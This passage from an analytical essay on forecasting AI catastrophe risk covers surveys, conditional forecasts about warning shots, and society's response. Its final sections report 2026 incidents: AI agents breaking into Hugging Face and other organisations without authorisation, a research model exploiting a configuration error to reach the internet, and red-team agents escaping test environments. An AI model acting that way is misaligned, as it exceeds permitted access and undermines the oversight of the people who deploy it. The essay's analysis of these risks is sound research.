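The arguments predict different signs:

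| Argument | If AGI comes early, takeoff is | Correlation between AGI year and risk |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AGI comes early because it is easy to build | Faster | Negative |
| Early AGI leaves less time to prepare | No prediction | Negative |
| A slow takeoff speeds up AI research | Slower | Either, since less preparation and a slower takeoff pull in opposite directions |
| A slow takeoff is safer, and likelier if AGI comes early | Slower | Positive, if the safer takeoff outweighs the lost preparation |
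| People answer from one overall mood | Faster | Negative |

The Summit figure of −0.25 is slight evidence that the fourth argument doesn't describe what attendees believe. We can't tell from it whether the mood or Kokotajlo's reasons explain their answers, because both would produce the same signs.

### Beliefs that one model doesn't explain

Richard Korzekwa, also replying to Heninger, tried to work out which beliefs a single view of AI could justify. He took the view that current research will lead to AGI by default and with little warning. Someone who holds it has reason to be pessimistic about timelines, takeoff, alignment and coordination all at once. But he listed four other beliefs that often accompany these and that the view doesn't obviously support:

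- Warning shots will produce no useful change in behaviour at all.
- Somebody will certainly pour resources into AGI, even against serious efforts to stop them.
- AI systems narrower than AGI have almost no strategic importance.
- Computing will almost certainly keep getting cheaper at about the current rate.

For example, a short timeline might explain a belief that society has no time to coordinate, but not a belief that institutions couldn't coordinate however long they had. Korzekwa thought a broader view that aligning anything is hard, whether an AI, an institution or a civilisation, could explain part of the list. Kokotajlo broadly agreed that these four should be only mildly correlated with views on timelines and takeoff, and said that measuring the correlation would show how strong people's general doom bias is.

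Another commenter, leogao, said that his own answers to the nine questions were correlated because they came from one underlying model. He thought people who reason well should end up agreeing on most questions and disagreeing about only a few that determine the rest. He leaned towards short timelines and a fast takeoff, and put the chance of extinction above 90% if nobody solves alignment. But he didn't expect it to be hard to teach an AI a value system, and he thought good governance was relatively easy to design if one ignores the problem of enforcing it. Someone answering purely from a gloomy mood would have little reason to make these exceptions, but he knew he was answering a charge of being generally gloomy, which may have encouraged him to look for them.

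### Bensinger's two questions

The May 2021 survey reported in *Existential risk from AI survey results* shows how closely two answers can be linked when the questions overlap. Rob Bensinger, who works at MIRI, asked roughly 117 people working on long-term AI risk how likely it was that the future would be drastically less valuable than it could have been because humanity hadn't done enough technical AI safety research. He also asked how likely this was to happen because AI systems didn't do what the people deploying them intended. Among the 44 who replied, the median answer was 20% to the first question and 30% to the second, and the means were about 30% and 40%.

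Bensinger published the individual answers in an anonymised spreadsheet and quoted 19 pairs of them with the respondents' comments. The correlation across those 19 pairs is about 0.72, nearly three times the Summit's. The 19 aren't representative, because people who gave high numbers tended to comment more, but one would expect a strong link because the two questions are largely about the same disaster. If researchers don't do enough safety work, the most obvious result is AI that doesn't do what people intended.

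The comments are more informative than the coefficient. One person who answered 25% and 30% said the numbers should be close because a civilisation willing to pause everything for a huge research effort would also be willing to give up some efficiency for safety. Another answered 20% and 90%, reasoning that technical research was necessary but far from sufficient. A third gave the research question the higher number, 73% against 70%, because research might also prevent AI disasters unrelated to misalignment. These respondents were reasoning about how the two questions differ, but mood could still have raised or lowered both numbers together.

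Because Bensinger didn't ask about timelines, his data can't show whether people who expected AGI sooner were more worried.

### Telling a mood from a model

A survey could distinguish between the two explanations by asking questions on which they predict different answers. Some of these questions are on Korzekwa's list. Heninger also suggested checking whether people who are pessimistic about one field are pessimistic about others. If AI safety researchers with high estimates of AI risk also give unusually high estimates for sea-level rise and pandemics, a theory about how hard AGI is to build can't easily explain it. A low opinion of governments might explain it, so the survey should include some disasters whose severity depends mostly on physics or biology.

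Kokotajlo's argument suggests a sharper test. If difficulty links early dates to fast takeoffs, the link should disappear and even reverse among people who agree about how much computing power AGI needs, as in the table of invented scenarios, because only Christiano's effect remains within each level of difficulty. If a mood is responsible instead, the gloomier people at each level of difficulty should still expect both an earlier date and a faster takeoff. The test requires a survey that asks about difficulty, date and takeoff separately, and that defines takeoff by something measurable, such as the time between Davidson's 20% level and full automation.

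Researchers could also ask for conditional answers. In an exchange with Kokotajlo, Christiano put the chance of a singularity at about 15% by 2030 and 40% by 2040. Kokotajlo told him that if he raised the 2030 figure to 50%, he should also expect a faster takeoff, less competent governments, less progress on alignment, fewer useful warning shots and a significantly higher risk of doom. A survey could ask respondents to make the same supposition. Someone with a model like Kokotajlo's should then change several answers and be able to explain why, while someone who sees no connection should not change any. People might still adjust their answers to match the tone of the supposition, so the survey should include a few questions whose answers shouldn't depend on the date.

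Researchers could give a random half of respondents new evidence about timelines and see whether their views on alignment or governance changed too, which would avoid relying on people to imagine a change of mind. Field tried something similar by randomly assigning respondents one of four readings, three about the dangers of technology and one ordinary news article about AI. Only 87 people got past the readings, and their opinions barely changed, so the experiment could show little about which beliefs follow from which.

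Sample size is a problem for all of these tests. A survey needs about 123 respondents to have an 80% chance of detecting a true correlation of 0.25, twice as many as the Summit provided, and comparing people who agree about difficulty takes even more. Researchers should also publish each person's full set of answers, as Bensinger did, so that others can test explanations the researchers hadn't thought of.

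## Forecasts conditional on warning shots

Christiano and Kokotajlo argued about what someone should conclude if AI arrived early. Researchers can similarly ask forecasters to suppose that an event happens, such as AI causing a disaster that kills thousands of people before 2030. A warning shot like this would affect a forecaster's estimate of catastrophe in two opposite ways. It would be evidence that alignment is hard, since AI presumably does more harm in worlds where nobody can make it reliable. It might also frighten governments and companies into lowering the risk. A single probability of catastrophe given a warning shot combines the two effects, so nobody else can tell how large the forecaster thought each one was.

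### Two effects in one number

She can split her estimate into worlds with and without a warning:

P(catastrophe) = P(warning) × P(catastrophe | warning) + P(no warning) × P(catastrophe | no warning)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that alignment is equally likely to be hard or easy. The chance of a warning shot is 60% if alignment is hard and 20% if it is easy, so 40% overall. Without a warning shot, the risk of catastrophe is 40% if alignment is hard and 4% if it is easy. After a warning shot, people take precautions that halve the risk in both cases.

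Three-quarters of all warnings occur in worlds where alignment is hard, so a warning raises the forecaster's probability that alignment is hard from 50% to 75%. If people ignored the warning, the risk of catastrophe would be 0.75 × 40% + 0.25 × 4% = 31%. Their precautions halve it to 15.5%. If no warning comes, the probability that alignment is hard falls to a third, and the risk is 16%.

| | Chance of this | Chance alignment is hard | Risk if people ignore warnings | Risk if they respond |
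| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Warning shot | 40% | 75% | 31% | 15.5% |
| No warning shot | 60% | 33% | 16% | 16% |
| Overall | 100% | 50% | 22% | 15.8% |

She thinks warning shots cut the total risk from 22% to 15.8%, but her two conditional answers, 15.5% and 16%, do not show this effect on their own. They are similar because a warning shot is evidence that the risk is higher, and people's response to it lowers the risk by almost exactly the same amount.

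If the precautions removed only a quarter of the risk, her estimate would be 23% after a warning and still 16% without one. Warnings would seem to raise the risk, although the precautions they prompted would lower the total from 22% to 18.9%. A researcher who wants to know how much she expects a warning to help also has to ask her how high the risk would be if the same warning came and nobody acted on it.

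### A project with two camps

In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute asked eleven people who were concerned about AI and eleven who were sceptical for dozens of conditional forecasts about it. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes the project as an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, recommended or approved the concerned participants. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters and two were experts.

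The main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. That meant either human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years, with fewer than a million people alive or a world economy smaller than $1 trillion a year. A world where AI took power but left billions of people alive didn't count, though many other studies would count it as a catastrophe. One concerned participant lowered an estimate from 65% to 55% after giving more weight to such worlds.

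The project followed the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022, which produced the estimates of 3% and 0.38% for extinction by 2100 mentioned earlier. According to Hadshar, 80 superforecasters and 89 experts took part in its four stages of forecasting and discussion. Neither group persuaded the other much. Some readers suspected that the superforecasters hadn't engaged with the arguments for AI risk, so the Institute gave the new groups eight weeks, reading material and moderated video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

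By the end, each side could summarise the other's arguments well, but they still disagreed. The sceptics' median rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, while the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. The two groups were much further apart than the experts and superforecasters in the tournament, partly because the Institute had chosen them because they disagreed.

### Scoring questions by how informative they are

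The Institute looked for cruxes, meaning questions that would resolve by 2030 and whose answers would change people's estimates for 2100. It asked each participant how likely an event was and how likely catastrophe would be if the event happened. It then used the participant's overall estimate to calculate the risk if the event didn't happen. The overall estimate must equal the average of the two conditional risks, weighted by the probabilities that the event does and doesn't happen.

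It scored each question by its value of information, which measures how much a forecaster expects her estimate to improve once she knows the answer. Call the event C and the catastrophe U. The score is:

P(C) × D[P(U | C), P(U)] + P(not C) × D[P(U | not C), P(U)]

Here D measures how far the new probability, *q*, is from the old one, *p*:

D(q, p) = q log(q ÷ p) + (1 − q) log[(1 − q) ÷ (1 − p)]

Because D uses logarithms, a move from 0.1% to 0.2% counts for more than it would if D measured only the change in percentage points. Rosenberg and colleagues also divide each question's score by the highest possible score, which a question would get if its answer told the forecaster for certain whether the catastrophe will happen. In their example, Alice puts the risk at 20% and gives an event a 35% chance. Her estimate would rise to 28% if the event happened and fall to 15.7% if it didn't. For her,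 the question of whether it will happen scores 2.1% of the maximum, which was high by the project's standards.

For the forecaster in the invented example, a question about warning shots would score about 0.005% of the maximum, because her estimate of the risk hardly changes whether or not one occurs. Yet she thinks warnings remove more than a quarter of the total risk. An event can therefore score low, because learning of it would barely change someone's forecast, and still do much to prevent or cause a catastrophe.

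### What would move each group

Participants spent about ten minutes on each of 33 questions and about an hour on each of four others. The table gives the median answers to some of these questions. The Institute calculated each median separately, so the figures in a row may not come from the same person or be exactly consistent with one another.

| Event by 2030 | Concerned: chance | Risk if it happens / if not | Sceptics: chance | Risk if it happens / if not |
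| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI causes over 10,000 deaths or $10 billion of damage in three days | 17% | 32% / 22% | 3% | 0.25% / 0.10% |
| AI causes two disasters, the second much larger (ten-minute forecast) | 9% | 37% / 23% | 0.2% | 0.32% / 0.10% |
| The same (one-hour forecast) | 5% | 17% / 23% | 0.25% | 1.3% / 0.10% |
| METR or a similar group finds that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown (one-hour forecast) | 25% | 25% / 23% | 1% | 1.0% / 0.10% |
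| Developers try to disable an expensive AI system after it seeks power | 30% | 30% / 18% | 5% | 0.20% / 0.12% |
| Two major powers are at war for at least a year | 11.5% | 40% / 19% | 2% | 0.20% / 0.12% |
| Countries enforce a pause of at least six months in AI capabilities research | 5% | 9% / 22% | 3% | 0.09% / 0.10% |
| Three of five named alignment researchers halve their risk estimates | 20% | 6% / 32% | 3% | 0.10% / 0.10% |
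| The median superforecaster puts the risk of extinction from AI at 5% or more | 30% | 28% / 17% | 5% | 1.0% / 0.02% |

A single large disaster would make both groups more worried. They may still have expected people to respond to it, since the invented forecaster's estimate also rose after a warning, even though precautions removed a quarter of the risk. Rosenberg and colleagues acknowledge that participants could have understood the conditional questions in two ways. Some might have considered only what the event would cause, and others everything it would reveal about the world. From the written explanations, the researchers think most people did the second, so they warn against using the answers to judge whether an event would be good or bad in itself.

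Answers to the question about two disasters changed considerably with more thought. The concerned participants' median estimate of the risk if both happened was 37% after ten minutes' thought but 17% after an hour, below the group's starting median of 25%. The sceptics' estimate rose from 0.32% to 1.3%. With more time, the concerned participants may have thought harder about how people would react. The Institute also clarified during the project that a terrorist attack with a weapon built using AI would count. Such an attack would provide little evidence about alignment but could still prompt action. The concerned participants also disagreed widely with one another, with one giving a 90% chance of extinction after two such disasters and another giving 6%.

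The concerned group split over the question about METR (then called ARC Evals) for similar reasons. One participant raised a 35% estimate by ten points because the finding would mean shorter timelines. Another would be slightly reassured that people were testing AI well enough to discover these abilities. A third, called Riley in the study, thought the finding would make both an adequate policy response and an early date more likely, and wrote, "I don't know how it all washes out." Riley settled on 35% if METR made the finding and 24% if it didn't.

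Most sceptics also thought the finding would be a bad sign. Their median forecast would rise tenfold, to 1%, although they gave the finding only a 1% chance. The one exception argued that the abilities might be very weak and that people would probably respond with more work on alignment and safeguards.

Some of the disagreement may come from what people imagine when they read a question. When asked about an AI system that resists being switched off, a concerned participant may picture it defying a powerful government, while a sceptic pictures a harmless case that only technically meets the definition. They could give very different conditional forecasts even if they would react identically to the same real event.

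### Why the best question barely narrows the gap

The METR question was the best the project found for bringing the two groups' forecasts closer together. The median pair on this measure was Blake, a sceptic who put the risk at 0.2%, and Yael, who put it at 22.9%.

| | Chance of the finding | Risk if METR makes it | Risk if not |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Blake | 15% | 0.22% | 0.196% |
| Yael | 31.5% | 30.5% | 19.4% |

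If METR makes the finding, the gap between the two sides will widen from 22.7 points to about 30. If it doesn't, the gap will shrink to about 19 points. Rosenberg and colleagues combine the two sides' probabilities of the finding into a single estimate of 22%, which gives an expected gap of about 21.7 points, one point less than the original. On their logarithmic scale, resolving this question would remove about 5% of the disagreement.

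The expected gap shrinks by this small amount only because Blake thinks METR is less likely to make the finding than Yael does, and Yael would lower her estimate if METR didn't make it. If Yael's 31.5% probability of the finding is right, the expected gap is still 22.7 points. She can't expect her own estimate to fall, because a coherent forecaster's two conditional estimates, weighted by probability, average to her current one.

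By the same rule, a sceptic who puts the risk at 0.1% can't consistently give more than a 10% chance of later raising it to 1% or more. One sceptic noticed a version of this problem during the project. They saw about a 50% chance that events in the next seven years would change their estimate, almost certainly upwards, so they raised it tenfold straight away.

Each group's most informative question about events before 2030 was whether people like them would change their minds. The concerned participants would learn a lot if alignment researchers became less worried, whereas the median sceptic would learn nothing from this. The median person in each group would learn nothing from six other questions, including whether the American economy would grow by 4% a year and whether the government would require tests of AI before deployment. But with only 11 people in each group, much of the ranking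 of questions could be due to chance. Rosenberg and colleagues repeatedly drew new samples from the participants and found that most of the sceptics' ranking was noise, while the concerned group's top questions stayed near the top.

### Longer horizons and broader outcomes

The groups came closest to agreeing when the Institute asked about a longer period and a broader set of bad outcomes: extinction, the loss of at least half the human population, and a fall in typical well-being to below four out of ten.

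| Outcome caused by AI | Concerned | Sceptics |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Existential catastrophe by 2100 (final estimate) | 20% | 0.12% |
| Over 60% of people die within five years, before 2100 | 32% | 1% |
| At least one of the broader bad outcomes before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| At least one of them in the next 1,000 years | 40% | 30% |

If we measure disagreement as a ratio, most of the convergence comes from broadening the outcome. The concerned group's estimate for existential catastrophe by 2100 was about 170 times the sceptics', but its estimate for the broader outcomes by the same date was less than five times theirs. In percentage points, however, broadening the outcome widened the gap from 20 to 27, and only the longer horizon narrowed it, to 10.

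The sceptics' 30% is 100% minus 70%, their median chance of avoiding all these outcomes. Their medians for the separate periods were 7.6% before 2100, 12% in the following century and 20% after that, which add up to nearly 40%. Medians for separate periods need not add up to the overall figure, so the 30% and 40% agree only roughly.

Both groups thought powerful AI would probably arrive this century. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance that AI would exceed human cognitive performance in over 95% of economically relevant areas by 2100, and the median concerned participant gave 88%. But the concerned group's median date for AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450. If the sceptics are right, people will have centuries to notice smaller failures and respond to them.

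### Asking about the response as well

Forecasts that each assume a single event don't show how informative a chain of events would be. The collaboration didn't collect forecasts that assumed two of the events together, so its data can't show, for example, how much a disaster followed by a six-month pause would change anyone's estimate.

The Forecasting Research Institute's conditional-trees study, which ran from May 2022 to October 2023, took a step towards this. The Institute describes a conditional tree as a simplified Bayesian network that experts build out of forecasting questions. Metaculus' *Conditional Trees* (2024) reports that 21 AI experts and a group of skilled generalist forecasters took part. Their ultimate question was whether AI would cause the human population to fall below 5,000 before 2100, which is much closer to literal extinction than most definitions of catastrophe.

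Metaculus also asks the public to forecast this outcome twice for each of the four earlier events that the study found most informative, once supposing that the event happens and once supposing that it doesn't. Because forecasters give both answers, an analyst can check whether they average to the overall estimate. This check wasn't possible in the collaboration, where the Institute calculated the second answer from the first.

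The study's questions included whether developers would shut down an AI system before 2050 because it sought power, and whether an AI catastrophe would occur by then and be followed by an insufficient response. The second question combines the warning with people's response to it.

In the earlier example, suppose that, however hard alignment is, half of all warnings lead to a response that removes the whole risk and the other half change nothing. A warning still halves the risk on average, so the forecaster's answers about a warning alone remain 15.5% if one occurs and 16% if none does. But if researchers ask about a warning followed by an inadequate response, her answers are 31% if that happens and 12% if it doesn't. This question is worth about 4.3% of the maximum, over 800 times as much as the question about a warning alone.

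### Carlsmith and Soares on whether warnings would help

Carlsmith and Soares disagree about how much warnings would help. If misaligned AI does a trillion dollars of damage, Carlsmith's estimates imply a 60% chance that humanity avoids a total loss of power, while Soares's imply a 5% chance.

Soares has two reasons for pessimism: capabilities may jump too suddenly to give much warning, and society may not learn from a warning if it gets one. In the invented example, these beliefs affect different parts of the calculation:

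Risk removed by warnings = P(warning) × risk after an ignored warning × share of that risk removed by the response

With the original numbers, the benefit is 40% × 31% × 50%, or 6.2 percentage points. If warnings were half as common and the response removed only a tenth of the risk, it would fall to 0.6 points. An impressive response to one incident would be evidence against Soares's second reason, but it wouldn't show that the most dangerous systems give any warning.

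His first reason also affects what to conclude from years without a warning. In the example, the absence of a warning lowered the risk from 22% to 16%, because a warning was three times as likely if alignment was hard. Suppose instead that dangerous systems seldom show early signs of danger, so the chance of a warning is 25% if alignment is hard and 20% if it is easy. Then the absence of a warning lowers the risk only to 21.4%. Someone who agrees with Soares about sudden jumps in capability should therefore lower their estimate only slightly after a period without warnings.

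Participants in the collaboration disagreed in similar ways. One sceptic expected people to stop AI or shut it down if it behaved in increasingly harmful ways. A concerned participant replied, in effect, that the leading laboratories weren't even taking straightforward safety measures already available.

The response to a warning could also increase the risk. Developers might train away the misbehaviour they had seen without fixing its cause, which would make a misaligned system look safer to deploy. If such a response raised the risk after a warning by a tenth, the total in the example would rise from 22% to 23.2%.

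### Whether forecasters move as they said they would

A conditional forecast is useful only if it describes how the forecaster would actually change her mind. Rosenberg and colleagues say there is little evidence on whether people can make such forecasts accurately. They dropped 13 logically incoherent answers, about 2% of the total.

The concerned participants often didn't expect new AI policies to change their estimates much. Their median estimate would be 20% if the American government adopted at least four of twelve proposed policies, and 23% if it didn't. The project accidentally tested this expectation, because public and political interest in AI risk grew while it was running, after the release of GPT-4. Three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates gave this growing interest as a reason. Their estimates fell from 60% to 30%, from 25% to 20%, and from 21% to 18%.

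The researchers consider this inconsistent with the earlier answers. It may be another case of people failing to update enough on something they only imagine, which Yudkowsky complained about in multi-step arguments. A more charitable explanation is that the median concerned participant already gave the policies a 65% chance, so their adoption would have been only mild good news, whereas at least one of the three said the actual reaction had exceeded their expectations. It is harder to explain this way why one person halved their estimate, although that person said the news was only part of the reason.

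The incidents of 2026 may provide a further test. The closest match is the question about developers trying to disable or destroy a power-seeking AI system. The system must have cost at least $10 million and shown one of the listed behaviours, which include autonomous hacking. OpenAI's agents plausibly met that part of the condition when they broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026, as METR reported. It is debatable whether containing the agents would count as trying to disable or destroy them. If it would, the participants' earlier answers imply a median of 30% for the concerned group and 0.20% for the sceptics, up from 25% and 0.10% at the start of the project.

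The break-in fits the other questions about danger poorly. It fell far short of 10,000 deaths or $10 billion of damage, and breaking into a company doesn't establish that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement found the last of these abilities unclear. It could mean starting new copies when someone switches one off, or infiltrating secure private computing clusters, which is much harder. These questions also stay open until 2030, so it is too early to treat them as resolved negatively.

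Asking the same 22 people for new estimates wouldn't show whether they had reacted to the break-in as they predicted. A sceptic who now gave 0.2% might have doubled her estimate because of the break-in, or raised it above 0.2% because of faster AI progress and then lowered it after seeing how governments responded. A cleaner test would compare each person's estimates from just before and just after an event with the conditional forecast they had given in advance.

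## Society's response as a link between danger and outcome

After an incident like the Hugging Face break-in, companies and governments may take precautions. Precautions help most in worlds where AI would otherwise be very dangerous. The total risk therefore depends partly on whether people respond most strongly in those worlds.

Suppose that the risk of catastrophe without precautions is equally likely to be 60% or 10%, and that precautions remove half of the risk on average.

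| Response | Share removed if danger is 60% | Share removed if danger is 10% | Risk left in each case | Total risk |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unrelated to the danger | 50% | 50% | 30% or 5% | 17.5% |
| Well aimed | 80% | 20% | 12% or 8% | 10% |
| Badly aimed | 20% | 80% | 48% or 2% | 25% |

If D is the danger and M is the share of it that precautions remove, the average remaining risk is:

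E[D(1 − M)] = E[D](1 − E[M]) − Cov(D,M)

This is the earlier covariance formula with a minus sign, because precautions lower the risk. The first term is 35% × 50% = 17.5% in every row. The covariance is 7.5 percentage points when the response is well aimed and −7.5 when it is badly aimed. If the response were unrelated to the danger, people would have to remove 71% of the risk in both worlds to bring the total down to 10%.

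The response a forecaster expects from society also determines how much new evidence on alignment should change her estimate of catastrophe. If she expects a well-aimed response and then learns that the danger is high, her estimate should rise only from 10% to 12%. If she expects a badly aimed one, it should rise from 25% to 48%. Two forecasters who agree about alignment can therefore revise their estimates by very different amounts after the same discovery.

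### Visibility, time and competition

*Sleepwalk bias, self-defeating predictions and existential risk* (Schubert, 2016) lists conditions that make people more likely to "sleepwalk" into a disaster they could have prevented. The disaster may arrive too fast or be hard to foresee, and the problem may prove technically harder than people thought. Voters may have more immediate worries, and rivals may be in conflict or may each leave the work to someone else.

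Most of these conditions could also occur alongside greater danger from AI. If alignment is hard, AI is more dangerous and any given amount of safety work achieves less. An AI system that deceives its testers is more dangerous than one that misbehaves openly, and it gives people less reason to act. When misbehaviour is visible, greater danger gives people more reason to act, since the worst systems attract the most attention.

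A law can't reduce the danger from AI if it takes effect too late. Suppose a fast takeoff and a slow one are equally likely, and the risk of catastrophe is 60% in the fast one and 10% in the slow one. A new law would remove 80% of the risk, but legislators can only pass it in time if takeoff is slow. Averaged across the two scenarios, the law removes 40% of the risk, and an analyst who applied that average to the mean risk of 35% would get a total of 21%. The correct total is 31%, because the law has no effect in the fast takeoff, where the risk is highest.

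Competition can raise the danger by rushing developers and make each of them less willing to stop. It is unclear how much a country would lose by slowing down. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese developers are six to seven months behind American ones, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they couldn't learn from American models and methods. Slower American progress would therefore slow China too. The article concludes that limiting American companies' computing power or research methods would shrink the American lead but probably not eliminate it, and that holding back finished models might not shrink it at all. Even if this is right, leaders who believe they would lose the lead will still refuse to slow down.

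### Do forecasters expect too little of people?

Schubert thinks forecasters too often assume that people won't act to avert a coming danger, and calls this sleepwalk bias. His examples include Marx's prediction that the ruling classes would fail to avert a revolution, and fears that computers would fail in the year 2000. He suggests that the bias arises because extending a trend is easier than working out how people will interrupt it, and because people confuse predictions of what will happen with warnings of what will happen unless someone acts.

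Commenters replied with disasters in which people wrongly trusted somebody to act, such as the First World War, the sinking of the Titanic and the 2008 financial crisis. Schubert answered that people do sleepwalk, but less often than others expect. One commenter pointed out that testing this would require a representative sample of predictions, which is hard to collect. Neither side had one. The year-2000 problem is also difficult to interpret, because a serious danger that people handled well can look the same afterwards as one that was never serious. In the example above, the well-aimed response leaves risks of 12% and 8%, and nobody could distinguish between them by observing only a few outcomes.

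Schubert also guesses that forecasters don't distinguish enough between situations where sleepwalking is likely and those where it isn't. This may matter more for AI than the average bias. A forecaster may be right that people will remove half the risk on average, but if she assumes they will do so in every world, she gets 17.5%, whether the true answer is 10% or 25%.

*My thoughts on the social response to AI risk* (Barnett, 2023) applies a similar argument to AI. Barnett says that many stories of AI catastrophe rely on the "assumption of an inattentive humanity", in which society notices the danger too late or does little about it. One example is researcher Marius Hobbhahn's scenario in which an AI-designed virus kills about 1,000 people and the public forgets such incidents as quickly as an oil spill. Schubert had objected that people understand oil spills, whereas this harm would come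 from a new technology that was getting more powerful every year.

Barnett expected regulation to become stricter as AI became more capable. His evidence was the burst of attention in 2023, when AI was still fairly harmless, including President Biden's executive order on AI, a British summit on AI safety and a statement by leading scientists about the risk of extinction. He gave a 60% to 90% chance that before 2035 the United States would adopt rules with sensible requirements for detecting deception in the most powerful models.

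Barnett's optimism about society's response depends on takeoff speed. One of his main reasons is that he expects capabilities to rise noticeably over years, which would give people time to study failures and adjust the rules. He contrasts this with Yudkowsky's older picture, in which a small team makes a breakthrough in a basement and an intelligence explosion follows within weeks or hours, leaving society little to respond to. Barnett and Yudkowsky therefore disagree about the response partly because they disagree about takeoff, and an analyst who treated these as separate disagreements would count some of the same evidence twice.

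### Late or clumsy responses

Governments may respond too slowly even if they are paying attention. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei compares political institutions to Treebeard, the talking tree in The Lord of the Rings who takes a whole day to say hello. He contrasts their pace with that of AI models, which went in four years from barely writing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies. Chatonsky (2026), in *Will AI be the risk we chose not to see?*, compares AI with climate change, where governments have spent forty years building institutions and disclosure rules that he still considers inadequate. He thinks people are barely taking AI risk seriously.

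Barnett worries more about bad rules than about missing ones. His example is the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, a 1998 American law that banned people from bypassing digital locks even when they weren't infringing copyright. Some critics say it discouraged research on cryptography and made computer systems less secure. If AI laws had a similar flaw, M could be close to zero, or even negative, despite a lot of activity. Barnett also accepts that alignment might be too hard for any normal amount of regulation to solve, though he sees no strong evidence for this.

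Government activity is therefore weak evidence that governments are removing much risk or that their response will last. Biden's order was one of Barnett's leading examples, and Trump revoked it in January 2025.

### What "given current efforts" leaves out

An analyst needs to know whether a forecaster has already accounted for society's response to the danger. Suppose a survey includes the question, "How likely is an AI catastrophe, given current efforts?" Some respondents will assume that efforts stay at today's level. Others will assume that efforts grow as the danger becomes clearer, since current efforts seem to be heading that way.

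Take a forecaster who expects a well-aimed response, and suppose for simplicity that current efforts remove almost no risk. She would say 35% if she read the question the first way and 10% if she read it the second way. An analyst could then make several mistakes:

| What the analyst does | Result | Mistake |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reports her 35% as the overall risk | 35% | Omits the future response |
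| Halves her 10% to allow for precautions | 5% | Counts the response twice |
| Halves her 35% to allow for precautions | 17.5% | Ignores the link between response and danger |

To recover her 10%, the analyst has to ask how much risk precautions would remove if the danger were high and how much they would remove if it were low.

It is easy to count society's response twice when using published estimates, because some already include it. Carlsmith's 40% for the step from trillion-dollar damage to disempowerment allows for people trying to stop the AI systems, so multiplying it by a further chance that governments fail to act would be double counting. Ord's 10% for AI risk this century assumes serious efforts to reduce that risk.

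The meaning of "current efforts" also changes over time. If a survey used the phrase in June 2026 and again in December, the December respondents would start from a world with more precautions. Their risk estimates might be lower even if they expected the same future as the June respondents.

*Predictions about catastrophic risks are often self-defeating* argues that some forecasts of this kind can't be accurate, because publishing them provokes a response that changes the risk. Suppose a government acts only if a trusted forecaster puts the risk at 10% or more, and that acting lowers the risk from 20% to 5%. Any forecast of 10% or more then brings the risk down to 5%, and any lower forecast leaves it at 20%, so no number she publishes can be right.

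The problem comes from the sudden threshold. If the government's efforts grew smoothly with her forecast, so that the risk was 30% minus half the number she published, a forecast of 20% would be accurate. In either case, she can avoid the problem by making conditional predictions, as the essay recommends. For example, "20% if the government does nothing and 5% if it acts" remains correct whatever the government does.

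### The response in 2026

In the summer of 2026, AI agents run by leading companies accessed outside computer systems without authorisation, with the Hugging Face break-in the best-known case. OpenAI later reviewed its models' activity more widely and by late October had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

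OpenAI reacted within weeks. In August, *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported that the company had paused frontier training and moved resources to safety. In September, a research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access, and OpenAI again paused training of its most capable models. This pause lasted 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. OpenAI had teams of agents attack its own defences, and they found previously unknown flaws that let them escape their test environments and reach the internet. The company fixed the flaws and resumed training on 1 October.

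Employees and executives also called for the industry to slow down. *Don't Pace the Frontier. Point It at Cancer* (2026), an opinion column in Townhall, reports that more than 1,300 people at leading AI companies signed an open letter urging the industry to "pace the frontier". Amodei then argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that companies should improve AI's capabilities more slowly so that safety work could keep up, because AI was increasingly helping to build its successors and the Hugging Face agents had shown what more capable systems might do on a larger scale. He proposed giving outside evaluators permanent access to AI companies, followed by coordination among democratic countries and then worldwide. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed that the industry needed to slow down.

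President Trump rejected CEOs' calls for an AI slowdown and told journalists that whoever wins with AI wins, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*. Garekar (2026), in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*, attributes Trump's position to the rivalry with China and considers major safety legislation unlikely before a major incident. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, quotes the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, describing Amodei's proposal as an attempt to hold back Chinese AI and preserve an American monopoly.

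Two weeks later, on 29 September, Trump and the leaders of six technology companies signed a one-page accord at the White House. The companies promised internal controls, a team to check that the controls work, outside auditors, and a board committee to review the audits. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) notes that the accord has no formal enforcement mechanism, though Trump called it "morally binding". Meanwhile, the Federal Trade Commission was investigating several AI companies under existing law. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) adds that a new federal task force had 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities, making its report due around early February 2027.

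The companies kept releasing new models through the autumn. On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and alignment. He said no incident had caused the delay, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, an Associated Press report. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that Anthropic also moved dozens of engineers from capabilities work to safety and related teams, and was moving more than 100 other employees. Amodei asked Congress to require testing and to block models whose safeguards had fallen behind their capabilities. Both measures were still proposals in early December.

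### How much one episode can show

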